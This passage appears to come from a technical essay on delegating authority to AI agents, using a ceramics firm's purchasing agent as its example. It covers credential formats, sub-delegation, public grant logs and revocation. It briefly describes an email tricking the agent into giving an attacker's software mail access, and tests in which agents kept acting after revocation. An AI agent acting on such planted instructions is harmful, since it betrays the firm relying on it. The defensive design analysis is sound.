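The published summaries of both measures describe human or corporate users and don't mention software agents. The Parliament's summary of the directive refers to authorising "a person" to represent the company, and Alfaro Águila-Real's example is a Spanish company that appoints a German lawyer or agent to register a branch. The wallet's term, "representatives", is looser but leaves open whether software could be one. A cautious company would name an employee as its representative and treat any software agent as that employee's tool.

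### Signatories and software agents

A signatory may serve for years, so a trip to the notary and a 19-day wait for an entry are tolerable. They would be impractical for one of the ceramics firm's sub-agents, which might exist for two minutes. But the firm approved its purchasing agent only once in 90 days, and an electronic log could easily record that approval. The fact that agents outnumber signatories is mainly a reason not to register every sub-agent.

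Liability is a harder problem for the analogy. A signatory who ignores the owner's private limits may have to pay damages, and someone who acts without any authority can be personally liable to the other party. This gives signatories a reason to stay within their authority even if nobody reads the register. A software agent has no money to pay damages and no career to protect. Either its principal, the service or the company that supplied the agent bears the loss, and their contracts may not specify which.

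German law also allows only human beings to hold a Prokura. The usual reason, which Beck discusses, is that a company holding one could change its managing director and so give the power to someone the owner hadn't chosen. Beck concludes that the owner can't accept this risk in advance. An earlier commercial code allowed a signatory to transfer a Prokura with the owner's consent, but the present code doesn't.

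An AI agent raises the same difficulty. The supplier could replace the model behind purchasing-01 without changing its name or key, and the ceramics firm's log entry would stay the same. Requiring a new entry for every new model would reveal the replacement, but if the model changed often, owners would again get so many alerts that they'd learn to ignore them.

### Standard scopes for agents

Anyone who has learned what a Prokura permits can understand every Prokura entry. If agents instead had ten separate permissions that could each be on or off, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, even before spending limits. With a list of eight standard scopes, readers would have to learn only eight definitions.

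*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, proposes an append-only record of each grant of authority to an agent. The record lists the agent's permitted purpose, trading partners, transaction types and payment systems, along with limits per payment and in total, dates, rules for passing authority on, and conditions for extra approval and revocation. This detail gives the principal precise control, and software can check the fields quickly. But an owner who received an alert would have to read through many fields to find the one that mattered.

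AI agents should not have authority as broad as a Prokura, which would let a purchasing agent commit a ceramics firm to buying 100 lawnmowers. Under German law, private limits on a Prokura don't affect third parties, because an innkeeper buying juice can't be expected to investigate them. But a bank's software can instantly compare a €340 invoice with a €500 limit, so limits in an agent's register entry could bind the services that receive its requests.

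Standard scopes with a few blanks for numbers would probably work better, such as "pay invoices, up to €__ each and €__ a month". The second blank would have prompted the ceramics firm's owner to set a monthly total. A monitor could also easily detect that a new agent's limit was €5,000 when the firm's previous agents had never exceeded €500. Attackers could no longer hide a large limit behind unusual wording.

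If the standard scopes were too broad, people would grant more than an agent needed, as a Vercel employee did by choosing "Allow All". The bank or the agent's supplier could enforce narrower limits privately, as a German owner can privately limit a signatory. The public entry would then show the most the agent could do, without publishing the firm's detailed spending rules.

Standard scopes would make an entry easier to read, but would not make a wrongful grant easier to recognise. Microsoft's permissions already have standard names, and consent phishing still works. Standard scopes would help most where the danger depends on how much authority is granted, as with payments, and less where an ordinary permission to read email is enough to cause harm.

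Only the owner or the owner's legal representative may grant a Prokura, so a signatory can't appoint another signatory. This standard term keeps the chain of authority in the register one step long. It would be especially hard to keep for AI agents, because the ceramics firm's purchasing agent hands work to 20 sub-agents a day.

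## When agents delegate to other agents

A sub-agent that compares an invoice with a delivery note has to read two emails, so the purchasing agent must pass on some of its authority, which is called *sub-delegation*. Most designs for it depend on *attenuation*, the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. For example, if the purchasing agent can read the whole "Suppliers" folder and pay invoices of up to €500, it might let the sub-agent read only those two emails for ten minutes and make no payments.

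Whether a grant log can show this depends on who creates the sub-agent's credential. If the purchasing agent asks an issuer for it, the issuer can log it. But some credentials let the agent make a copy with narrower permissions without telling the issuer, so the copy may not appear in the log.

### Asking the issuer

OAuth has an extension for this called token exchange. The purchasing agent sends the authorization server its own token and another that identifies the sub-agent. The server returns a new token that still names the owner as the person the work is for, with an "actor" claim that names the sub-agent. That claim contains a second actor claim, which names the purchasing agent. If the sub-agent repeats the exchange for a helper of its own, the resulting token has one more nested actor claim.

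The nested names show who passed authority to whom, but not how much authority each agent had. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a draft list of requirements, Reece (2026) points out that token exchange gives a service no general way to check that every step narrowed the authority or that the principal stayed the same throughout. The service has to trust the issuer on both.

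APKI, Sharif's proposal for agent certificates, puts more of the chain into the credential:

1. The purchasing agent sends the certificate authority its own certificate and the permissions it wants for the sub-agent.
2. The authority checks that the certificate is valid and that the agent's trust score is high enough for it to delegate.
3. It checks that the sub-agent's permissions, spending limits and trust score would not exceed the agent's own.
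4. It checks the depth of the chain. An agent that a person authorised directly has depth 0, and Sharif recommends a maximum of five.
5. It logs the sub-agent's certificate and issues it with a hash of the purchasing agent's certificate inside.

The hash identifies the parent's certificate but doesn't contain it. Sharif recommends that services follow the chain upward to check for themselves that authority narrows at each step, which requires a copy of every certificate above the one they received. The purchasing agent replaces its certificate every half hour, and Sharif doesn't specify what happens to a sub-agent if its parent's certificate expires before its own.

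A limit on depth doesn't limit the number of agents. If the purchasing agent and every agent below it started 20 sub-agents each, five levels would contain 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 + 3,200,000, or about 3.4 million agents. The ceramics firm has only one level of sub-agents, which finish within minutes, so each needs one certificate. Over the 90 days, the log would gain 20 × 90 = 1,800 entries on top of the purchasing agent's own.

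### Narrowing a credential offline

A *macaroon* is a token whose holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone. It uses HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key along with a message. Suppose the mail provider has a secret key K and gives the purchasing agent a macaroon with the tag t0. The agent adds two restrictions:

```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 7f3a: read the Suppliers folder")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "only messages 8841 and 8842")
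t2 = HMAC(t1, "expires at 09:14")
```

The agent gives the sub-agent the three pieces of text and t2, but keeps t0 and t1. The sub-agent could add a third restriction by using t2 as the next key. It can't remove the time limit, because it would need t1, which nobody can in practice calculate from t2. When the sub-agent presents the macaroon, the mail provider uses K to recalculate all three tags and compares the last one with the tag it received.

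Only someone with K can do that check. *5G-WAVE* makes the same point when it contrasts macaroons with a system whose proofs any user can verify. The firm's bank and mail provider accept credentials from one issuer, so both would need K, and the bank could then create macaroons for the mailbox.

Biscuit, another token format, avoids this with public-key signatures. Each block of restrictions contains a new public key, and the holder signs the next block with the matching private key. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can check the result. In UCAN, each party that delegates authority signs a statement that names the recipient's key and refers to the authority the signer received, so a service can also see who held the authority at each step. A macaroon doesn't show this unless someone writes it into a restriction, because two restrictions could come from two agents or from one.

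Holders have been able to delegate like this for years. *Distributed Authorization in Vanadium* (2016) describes a framework that uses chains of certificates and has no identity provider that everyone must trust by default. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), mentions CAPMAS, which chooses a scope for an AI agent by matching the scope's meaning to the task, then enforces it with macaroons. CAPMAS may choose a poor scope, but no later agent can widen it.

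The offline method is the obvious choice for the purchasing agent. The agent can prepare a sub-agent's credential almost instantly, even when the issuer is unavailable. The public log contains one entry, the owner's original grant, no matter how many sub-agents the agent starts.

### What a monitor could infer

| Question | Log with every sub-delegation | Log with only the original grant |
|---|---|---|
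| Who holds authority? | The purchasing agent and 1,800 sub-agents, by key or name | The purchasing agent, with no count of its sub-agents |
| How wide is it? | The scope of each credential | An upper limit, if services enforce attenuation |
| How deep does it go? | The number of steps from the owner to each agent | At most the depth the entry allows, if services can count the steps |

If the bank enforces attenuation, no sub-agent can make a €5,000 payment under a €500 grant, whether or not its credential is in the log. The owner can therefore tell from the log entry for the original grant how large any single payment could be.

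She can't judge the worst total that way, because attenuation compares each sub-agent with its parent but doesn't add the sub-agents together. The payments bot in Sharif's sample certificate may spend £5,000 a day. It could give 20 sub-agents the same limit without breaking the rule, and together they could spend £100,000 a day. A monitor could find this in a full log by adding up the limits. The bank could prevent it by counting every payment against the original grant, which would work with either kind of log.

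A full log of 1,800 names would also help the owner less than she might expect. Suppose an attacker uses an email to trick the purchasing agent into giving the attacker's software access to the supplier mail. The log would show the software's credential, but its key would be as unfamiliar as every sub-agent's. A list of expected sub-agents wouldn't help, because the purchasing agent would probably write it, and the owner couldn't judge 20 alerts a day herself.

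A full log would grow far faster than a log of original grants. If a million firms used similar agents, the full log would gain 20 million sub-agent entries a day, more than six times the roughly 3 million certificates that Let's Encrypt issues daily. The log of original grants would gain about 11,000 entries a day if each firm renewed its grant every 90 days.

### Four remedies

A rule could require every sub-delegation to be logged, with services refusing credentials that lack a receipt from the log. Offline credentials would then have to be logged before use, which removes their main advantage. If the log took 24 hours to add entries, a sub-agent that lives for two minutes would finish long before a monitor could see the delegation. The full record would still help investigators afterwards, but it would also reveal how many invoices the firm handles each day, which makes it close to a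 public action log.

The owner could instead limit sub-delegation in the original entry, as the firm does with "one level", or ban it. This adds one field to the entry. The service must be able to count delegation steps to enforce a limit, so this approach suits UCAN or APKI better than plain macaroons. A ban is easy to get around. The purchasing agent could lend a sub-agent its own key, or fetch messages on the sub-agent's behalf and pass them along. In both cases, the requests would appear to come from the purchasing agent. A ban therefore makes the purchasing agent answerable for everything done with its credential, but can't ensure that it works alone.

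As a compromise, the agent could commit to each sub-delegation by hashing the full record together with a random number, which stops outsiders from guessing the contents. It could combine each day's hashes in a Merkle tree and publish only the root, which would add 90 entries in 90 days. If the firm later disputed a payment, it could reveal the relevant record and prove that the record existed that day. But nobody would get a useful alert, and a compromised agent could leave out the record that mattered. Services could guard against omissions by requiring proof that each credential's record is in the tree, but sub-agents would then have to wait for the next root before using their credentials.

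The last remedy is for the service to check the whole chain when it receives a request. The bank verifies each signature and refuses a credential that is wider than its parent or too many steps from the owner. It does this before it pays, so it can block an unauthorised payment, which a log cannot do. However, the bank can learn something from the chain about how the firm organises its agents. Cryptographers have designed credentials that hide the path while proving that it exists, but *PCC* (2026) notes that in early versions the proof grew with every step, which adds work for the holder each time it uses the credential.

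For delegation within one firm, the most practical approach is probably to include a depth limit in the original log entry and have services check the chain and count spending against the grant. The log then records the outer limit of what the chain can do, but not the actual chain of authority. This weakens the fourth premise but keeps most of the protection it was meant to provide.

### WAVE

A system can also store every sub-delegation and encrypt its contents. *WAVE* (Andersen, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which any participant can pass on part of its permissions without asking a central service. By then, people had used the system for two years to control 800 internet-connected devices.

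Each delegation in WAVE is a signed record from one participant to another. Someone who wants to use a permission presents a path of these records that starts with the owner of the resource. The records sit on servers that participants don't have to trust. Andersen (2019), in *Decentralized Authorization with Private Delegation*, his dissertation on the system, introduces its encryption with a simplified version. For the ceramics firm it would work like this:

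1. The owner encrypts the grant so that the purchasing agent can open it.
2. The purchasing agent writes a delegation for the sub-agent, puts its own decryption key inside, and encrypts the whole record for the sub-agent.
3. The sub-agent opens its delegation, takes out the purchasing agent's key and uses it to open the owner's grant.
4. The sub-agent now has the complete path and can use it as proof.

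In this version the sub-agent could also open every other grant the purchasing agent had received. The full design ties each key to particular permissions and dates, which hides most of the unrelated records. An outsider sees who received a delegation, but not who gave it or what it permits. The storage server can also see when people store and fetch records.

This privacy makes WAVE a poor grant log for the firm's monitor. The monitor can't search for grants in the firm's name because WAVE encrypts the giver's identity. A sub-agent can read the grants above it, which is enough to prove its authority to a service. But the owner needs to read the grants her agent has made, and the encryption scheme alone doesn't let her.

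WAVE's storage is more useful as a model because it can prove to the bank that no revocation is on record, which an ordinary log can't do. Andersen uses three Merkle trees. The first lists every operation, the second is a searchable map that can prove whether a record is present or absent, and the third lists every past root of the map. The third tree makes it possible to detect a server that removes a revocation, answers one query and then puts the revocation back. An auditor can find any such trick in a client's past if the client sends it just one value, perhaps once a day.

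Andersen measured an average of 10.7 milliseconds to store a small record and 10.4 to fetch one, including the proofs. A single server began to slow down at about 110 writes or 200 reads a second. If writes were spread evenly over the day, 110 a second would be enough for about 475,000 agents with 20 sub-agents each. An earlier version on an Ethereum blockchain could not keep up with ten new delegations a second. Creating a delegation took 43.7 milliseconds on a laptop, so the purchasing agent would spend about 79 seconds creating all 1,800. These tests used a research system under simple loads, but they suggest that computing time is a weak reason for leaving sub-delegations out of a log. The stronger reason is that few people could use the entries.

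### Chains across organisations

Suppose a pallet of clay goes missing. The purchasing agent gives a freight company's agent access to the messages about that order, and the freight company's agent passes it on to a claims contractor. The ceramics firm knows about the freight company but may never have heard of the contractor. Reece observes that no single organisation sees the whole of such a chain, so each has to keep records that investigators can later join.

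The mail provider has to decide whether to accept the contractor's credential. Asking the ceramics firm's issuer each time would slow every request and, as with the bank's revocation checks, reveal when the agents were working. Reece therefore requires that the provider be able to decide using only the credential and information it has already stored. The provider's revocation data also need a maximum age, after which it should refuse requests.

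The service also needs to know whose signatures it is checking. It can download the freight company's public key automatically, but somebody has to confirm at least once that the key belongs to that company. Reece accepts that no mechanism removes this first step. If the company signs each new key with its old one, the step doesn't have to be repeated.

Handovers between organisations are better candidates for a public log than handovers to sub-agents within a firm. They are presumably rarer, and the owner might recognise the name of an unexpected company. Each entry would have to name the original principal. If the freight company logged its handover to the contractor under its own name, a monitor searching for kiln.example would miss it. Reece likewise requires that no intermediary can change the principal's identity unnoticed, but does not require the records to be public. The organisations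 could keep the records private and publish only commitments to them.

### Where the record ends

Some systems can't carry a delegation chain. The clay supplier's web shop might accept only an API key that belongs to the ceramics firm. If the purchasing agent and its sub-agents all use that key, the shop's records won't show which agent placed an order, or whether the owner placed it herself. A shared account causes the same problem. Even if the log fully records the grant to the purchasing agent, nothing connects that grant to the order.

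This problem is older than AI agents. *End-to-end authorization*, a systems paper from 2000, describes how boundaries between organisations, networks and protocols force applications to authorise each step separately. The service at the far end gets information about the authority of the program that contacted it directly, but not about why that program was entitled to make the request.

Reece separates three cases, where an agent uses delegated authority correctly, misuses it within its scope, or reaches the same resource by another route, such as the owner's saved login. Checks on the delegated credential apply to the first two cases but not the third. In the third case, even a log of every sub-delegation would show only that the agent had a narrow credential, while the agent was using a broad one.

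Keeping other credentials out of the agent's reach would help. Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey leave service credentials with an intermediary, which checks the agent's request and then makes the call. For the web shop, the intermediary could hold the API key and record which grant justified each order. The shop still couldn't verify the chain, but the firm could trace an order back to a grant. This works only if the agent can't get another copy of the key, for example from an old email or configuration file.

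### Revoking part of a chain

Withdrawing the owner's original grant is the simple case. If every sub-agent's credential includes the original grant number, the bank can check whether that grant has been revoked and refuse all the sub-agents at once, without needing a list of them.

Withdrawing one step in the middle is harder. If the log records only the original grant, the owner has no entry for that step to revoke, so she might have to cancel the whole grant and make a new one. APKI has an entry for each certificate, and when an authority revokes one, it must also revoke every certificate below it. Sharif wants the authority's online status service to show these revocations within a second, partly because a sub-agent that learned of a revocation in advance could rush to act before it took effect.

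Even this can fail when a chain crosses organisations. An APKI authority issues certificates only for its own domain, so the ceramics firm's authority wouldn't have issued the freight agent's certificate and might have no record of the contractor's. Sharif describes how an authority searches its own index of descendants, but not how it would trigger the same search by another company's authority.

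Removing everything below a revoked step can also remove too much. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent and its bookkeeping agent both use the same invoice checker, and the owner stops the purchasing agent from using it. The bookkeeping agent still needs the checker. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right result for this situation. If G is the network of delegations and e is the one the owner withdraws, the agents that should lose authority are

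T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents with at least one valid path from a trusted starting point, and the backslash means "except those in". The checker still has a path through the bookkeeping agent, so it isn't in T(e) and keeps working. Without that path, the checker would lose its authority, and so would any agent that depended only on the checker.

The calculation has to be separate for each permission. If the purchasing agent was the only one that let the checker read supplier mail, the checker should lose that access even though it keeps its bookkeeping work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that a surviving agent has to switch explicitly to a path without the withdrawn delegation, and that the system must account for work already under way.

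Liu and colleagues tested the definition on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one parent. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of authority. Removing everything below the withdrawn step gave the right result in 35.7% of cases. Searching only within one organisation gave the right result in 49.0%, and missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another organisation.

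In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another parent, the first method wrongly removed the agent and VERA kept it. This follows from how the methods work, and the researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the results don't show how often real systems would fail. Giving the checker a separate certificate from each parent would also avoid some of these errors, because revoking one would leave the other valid. Sub-agents created under the revoked certificate would still need new certificates.

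Simultaneous withdrawals can also cause the opposite error, in which an agent keeps authority it should lose. Suppose the owner stops both agents from using the checker. A program that processes each withdrawal separately will remove nothing, because each time the checker still has its other parent. Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random networks, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of them.

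A service can't calculate T(e) from a log that contains only original grants, because the sub-delegations are missing. VERA can supply the evidence privately. The service receives a valid path for each agent that keeps its authority and, for each agent that loses it, a complete list of the delegations that agent had accepted. The organisation that runs the agent signs this list, so nobody can hide a parent that still has authority. With 1,000 agents, checking the evidence took about 230 milliseconds, and the service does this once per revocation rather than on every request. The evidence was about two-thirds the size of the full network, so it reveals much of the firm's structure to the service.

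Liu and colleagues leave it to other systems to deliver revocations on time and detect organisations that sign conflicting records. A public log could help with both, at least for delegations between companies. Its revocation entries would need to state whether the owner is withdrawing one delegation or shutting an agent out altogether. For example, if a thief has the invoice checker's key, the delegation path through the bookkeeping agent should end too.

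## Short-lived credentials as an alternative

Credentials that last only a few minutes may not need a way to be cancelled. If the purchasing agent's credential expired every five minutes, the ceramics firm could stop the agent by telling the issuer not to renew the credential. The bank wouldn't have to download revocations, and a thief who copied the credential would soon lose access. A public log would seem to add little, because a bad credential would often expire before a monitor's email arrived. But this argument is incomplete, and the fifth premise, that logging adds something short lifetimes don't provide, depends on what it leaves out.

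### Rivest's case against revocation lists

The argument goes back to 1998, when the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* These are signed lists in which issuers periodically name the certificates they have withdrawn. Rivest proposed doing without them, reasoning that whoever accepts a certificate bears the risk of a mistake and should therefore decide how recent the evidence must be. For example, a weekly list is inadequate if the badge checker at the door of a sensitive room requires evidence of employment from the past day.

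Rivest also thought the holder should collect this evidence, since the holder can ask the issuer as easily as the acceptor can. The simplest evidence is a newly issued certificate, which a recently fired employee couldn't get. Under this rule, the bank could demand a credential less than five minutes old for a payment, and the mail provider could accept one issued that morning.

He suggested that certificates carry three dates. An agent's credential might be definitely good from 09:00 to 09:05 and probably good until 10:00, after which nobody should accept it. The bank could accept it only until 09:05, while the mail provider could accept it until 10:00.

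Blackburn and colleagues apply a similar rule to agents, with a separate maximum age for each piece of evidence. They point out that a signature and an expiry date don't show whether anyone has revoked the credential, or the authority behind it, since the issuer created it. If the issuer renews a credential without rechecking the grant, the bank has a five-minute-old credential but much older evidence of the firm's consent.

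Rivest treated stolen keys as a separate problem. The owner of a stolen key would publish a "suicide note" signed with that key, and a network of bureaus would share the note. Other key owners would show a recent "certificate of health" from a bureau, stating that the bureau had received no such note for their key. His design has no revocation lists, but somebody still has to notice the theft and report it.

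### Revocation and expiry on the web

Web browsers used to query an authority through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether a certificate was still valid. If no answer came, browsers usually accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing it would have made websites unreachable whenever an authority's server failed. An attacker who could intercept a victim's connection could often block the query too, so the check was weakest during an attack. The authority could also see from the queries which sites people were visiting.

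Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes revocation information only in lists. Browser makers condense such lists and send them to browsers in advance. Firefox's version, CRLite, uses Certificate Transparency logs to find the certificates it must cover, so public logging has helped improve revocation.

Certificate lifetimes have also fallen. Since January 2026 Let's Encrypt has offered all its users optional certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. They contain no address for checking whether they have been revoked, because industry rules don't require one for certificates this short-lived. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set those rules, voted in April 2025 to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in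 March 2029.

The same vote limits how long an authority can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. By 2029 the limit will be 10 days. Without a limit, an authority could keep renewing 47-day certificates based on one old check.

Chrome still requires log receipts for six-day certificates. A short lifetime limits how long a false certificate works, but it doesn't help the domain's owner discover that someone has obtained one.

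### A stolen credential and a wrongful grant

Suppose an agent replaces its credential only when it expires. If a thief copies the credential at a random moment and can't renew it, the time left is equally likely to be anything between zero and the full lifetime *L*. On average, the thief can use it for *L*/2, or 30 minutes for a one-hour credential.

Because APKI agents should renew halfway through a certificate's lifetime, a thief who copies the current certificate gets one with between 30 and 60 minutes left, or 45 on average. For a lifetime of *L*, the average is 3*L*/4. Malware that stays on the agent's machine can extend this time by copying each new certificate as it arrives.

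If the thief made a €500 payment every ten seconds, the firm could lose €90,000 in even 30 minutes, provided its account held that much. The sample grant would permit this because it doesn't limit the total amount paid.

Suppose one of the bank's forty issuers creates a wrongful 90-day grant in the firm's name, and the attacker renews a one-hour credential every hour. The bank finds each of the 2,160 credentials correctly signed and in date, so the attacker has access for the whole 90 days.

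If the firm discovers the grant after a time *D* and the issuer immediately stops renewing it, the attacker's access lasts at most

*D* + *L*

With *D* at 30 days and *L* at one hour, the total is 30 days and one hour. Reducing the credential's lifetime to five minutes would shorten the total by only 55 minutes, whereas discovering the grant after one day would shorten it by 29 days. A monitored log can reduce *D* by helping people discover the grant sooner.

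OAuth access tokens are already short-lived, and *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives their lifetime as 15 to 60 minutes. Yet consent phishing can give attackers access for months, because they also receive a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens. Shortening the lifetime of access tokens would only make attackers use the refresh token more often.

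The case for short-lived credentials would be stronger if grants also expired quickly, as domain checks on the web increasingly do. If the firm's owner had to renew each grant weekly, she would approve it 13 times in 90 days instead of once. If an attacker had deceived her once, she might refuse the next time, though she might also click "approve" from habit. Weekly renewal wouldn't stop a dishonest issuer, who wouldn't need her approval.

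Grants could be even shorter and cover one task each, such as buying a single flight. Attackers would have less to exploit, but the public log would list the principal's tasks and start to resemble an action log.

### What renewals would cost the log

Sharif describes expiry as APKI's primary means of revocation, alongside revocation lists that authorities refresh at least every minute and OCSP for immediate checks. Every renewal also goes into the logs. Over *T* days, an agent that renews at half-life creates 2*T*/*L* entries, with *L* in days. APKI permits lifetimes from five minutes to 24 hours:

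| Certificate lifetime | Average time left after theft | Entries a day | Entries in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 18 hours | 2 | 180 |
| 1 hour (default) | 45 minutes | 48 | 4,320 |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 576 | 51,840 |

Halving the time a thief can use a stolen certificate doubles the number of log entries. If a million firms each ran one purchasing agent with one-hour certificates, the logs would gain 48 million entries a day. Almost all of them would repeat an approval that was already public.

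The log could instead record the standing grant but not its renewals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours a similar division between a stable identity record and short-lived, narrow authority. It also warns that an agent approved to read a calendar could later gain access to email or payments without a change to its code, for example if someone connects a new tool. It recommends a new approval or a revised scope for such changes, which would warrant a new log entry, unlike a renewal with the same scope.

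Services would have to reject any short-lived credential without a logged grant. They would also have to check the agent's key. Otherwise, a dishonest issuer could put the firm's real grant number on a credential for an attacker's agent without adding anything to the log. The sample entry contains a hash of the purchasing agent's public key, so the bank could require the agent to sign either each payment order or each new hourly key with the matching private key. A thief who stole that private key could still pass this check, so the agent should keep it in secure hardware.

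Batching would also reduce the volume. An issuer could put each hour's credentials in one Merkle tree and log only the root, which would add 24 entries a day however many customers it had. But monitors can't search a root for the firm's name, and if the issuer also published the credentials, monitors would still have 48 million a day to read.

*Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update* (Naor and Nissim, 1998) suggests a more useful kind of batching. It presents a scheme for systems that frequently reissue certificates instead of revoking them, in which one common message updates every certificate. A grant log could do the same by recording each grant once and having the issuer sign an hourly statement that covers every grant still in force. The agent would show the bank its original entry and a short proof from the latest statement. The bank would get recent evidence, as Rivest wanted,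 and the monitor would have only one entry to read for each grant.

### Sigstore's ten-minute certificates

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, logs certificates that last about ten minutes. It works like this:

1. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and her software creates a new key pair.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to her email address. Fulcio also records the certificate in a public log.
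3. Her software signs the new release and discards the private key.
4. Another public log, Rekor, records the signature with the certificate and a hash of the release.

Someone who downloads the release a year later receives an expired certificate, but a trusted timestamp can show whether the developer signed the release during the ten minutes it was valid. Rekor originally supplied the time, while its second version relies on a separate timestamp service. The developer can also search the logs for certificates and signatures in her name that she didn't request.

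A bank that pays an invoice immediately doesn't need to verify an old credential. But if the firm disputes the payment in January, after the grant has ended, the bank has to show that the agent had authority on 6 October. A clay supplier might also keep an order that the agent signed and check it weeks later. In both cases, it would help to have the log entry for the standing grant, a copy of the credential and a timestamp for the signed order.

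Sigstore is a weaker precedent for publishing grants without actions, because its log, Rekor, records every signature. Developers usually want the public to know they signed a release, but a ceramics firm has no such reason to publish each payment.

Some agent designs also combine short-lived credentials with logging. In the Internet-Draft *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, Yakung (2026) proposes a short-lived token that contains a hash of the human instruction behind the task, and an append-only audit log that records every event in the token's life. The hash could help show which instruction the agent received, even after the token expires.

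### Calls after a revocation

A minute's delay matters more when the credential belongs to software. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, measures the delay by the number of calls an agent can make after its principal has revoked its authority. If the agent makes *v* calls a second and its credential lasts *L* seconds, it could make up to *v* × *L* calls. Parakhin simulated four methods with an agent that made 100 calls per time step:

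| Method | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Wait for a credential to expire after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Have the agent check its authority during use | 2,400 |
| Send the revocation to the agent, with a 5-step delay | 500 |
| Limit each credential to 50 uses | 50 |

These results mostly follow from the formulas behind the simulation, but they show the advantage of limiting uses as well as time. At 400 calls a day, the ceramics firm's agent would use up eight 50-use credentials, far fewer than APKI's 48 certificates. However, somebody has to count the uses. If the bank and the mail provider accepted the same credential but kept separate counts, the agent could use it 100 times. The limit also restricts the agent's total uses only after a revocation, because until then the issuer will keep supplying new credentials.

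Deochake's system limits the duration of access more tightly. A parent agent regularly signs a short message called a *heartbeat*, and each sub-agent must include a recent one when it contacts a service. The service checks the heartbeat with its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it doesn't need to contact an issuer. If someone stops the parent, its sub-agents lose access once their last heartbeat is too old.

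With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, this takes at most about 40 seconds. Deochake calls this a 90-fold improvement on OAuth (one hour divided by 40 seconds), and it is a 7.5-fold improvement on a five-minute certificate. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all the sub-agents lost access within the predicted time. In tests with real agents, the system made tool calls take 0.71% longer.

The heartbeat has to come from an agent that someone can stop. Someone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep signing, and services would then need a network message telling them to stop trusting the key. A broken connection between parent and sub-agent also ends the sub-agent's access, even if nobody has revoked anything. Heartbeats would make poor log entries, since one every 10 seconds would add 777,600 entries in 90 days.

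### From the issuer to the service

Services often check agents' requests through gateways, which keep their own copies of current permissions. Revoking a permission at the issuer doesn't change these copies until the news reaches each gateway. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a signed message about it.
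3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver checks and stores the message.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent.
6. The agent causes no further effects during a stated period.

The first four stages can succeed while a gateway still accepts the agent. To test this, the researchers ran eight gateways, four behind each of two receivers. They blocked one receiver from contacting its gateways but let it acknowledge and store the revocation as usual. Of 225 calls made afterwards, the four gateways cut off from the revocation allowed 112, and all 112 changed a file or a database. When the revocation reached every gateway, all 225 calls failed. The 112 in 225 reflects how the researchers assigned the calls, so it doesn't show how often real revocations fail.

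They also tested a live agent on ten file and database tasks, twice each. With normal delivery, the agent attempted 31 calls after the revocation, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 calls, and 145 of them had effects. The two totals aren't directly comparable because an agent often stops trying when a gateway refuses it. Very few of the runs completed their tasks, so they are better evidence of what an agent can do after a revocation than of how a capable agent would behave.

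A public log could deliver revocations, with gateways downloading new entries at regular intervals. In a separate model with 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues compared log polling with sending messages directly and repairing missed deliveries through another route. When the model suppressed 20% of messages, log polling let through about 50.5 calls per gateway that should have failed, compared with 0.9 for the direct method. At 50% suppression, the direct method needed 9.5 messages per gateway, which exceeded the researchers' limit, while log polling needed six. A log may therefore work better as a backup and permanent record than as the fastest way to deliver revocations.

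### Work already in the queue

Suppose that on 11 November the purchasing agent schedules a €480 payment for the 15th, and the owner revokes the grant on the 12th. The bank accepted the order while the grant was valid, so unless it checks again before paying, neither the revocation nor the credential's expiry will stop the payment.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* examines work of this kind, including queued messages, reservations and credentials that an agent created before the revocation. A cancellation request isn't enough to stop such work. *Airlock* (2026) compares agent frameworks and notes that the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) attempts to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools, the receiver can ignore a cancellation.

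*Authorization Revocation* therefore combines two controls. The issuer first retires the principal's grant and creates no more authority under it. Each service then installs a "fence", a check just before an action takes effect that blocks work still depending on the retired grant. In the example, the bank would check the grant again on 15 November before sending the €480.

The researchers compared these controls in a local test suite with simulated services. When they only cancelled the task, the service accepted the late effect in both runs. When they retired the grant but installed no fence, the service accepted the effect in the one run they tried. With both controls, the service rejected the late effect in both runs and in two further tests with a restarted process and an out-of-date one. All 17 cases in the suite ended as expected, but none involved a real provider.

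The system reports a revocation as complete only if every registered service has supplied the necessary evidence. If a service can't show that it has installed a fence, the result is "indeterminate", no matter how long the principal waits. A complete result doesn't undo a payment the bank accepted before its fence was in place.

A revocation entry in a public log could give every service the grant number and the time of withdrawal, but the bank would have to match that number to payments in its queue. It would need to store the grant number with every scheduled payment, because the credential that authorised the payment would have expired by 15 November.

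## What a grant log reveals, and what key transparency can hide

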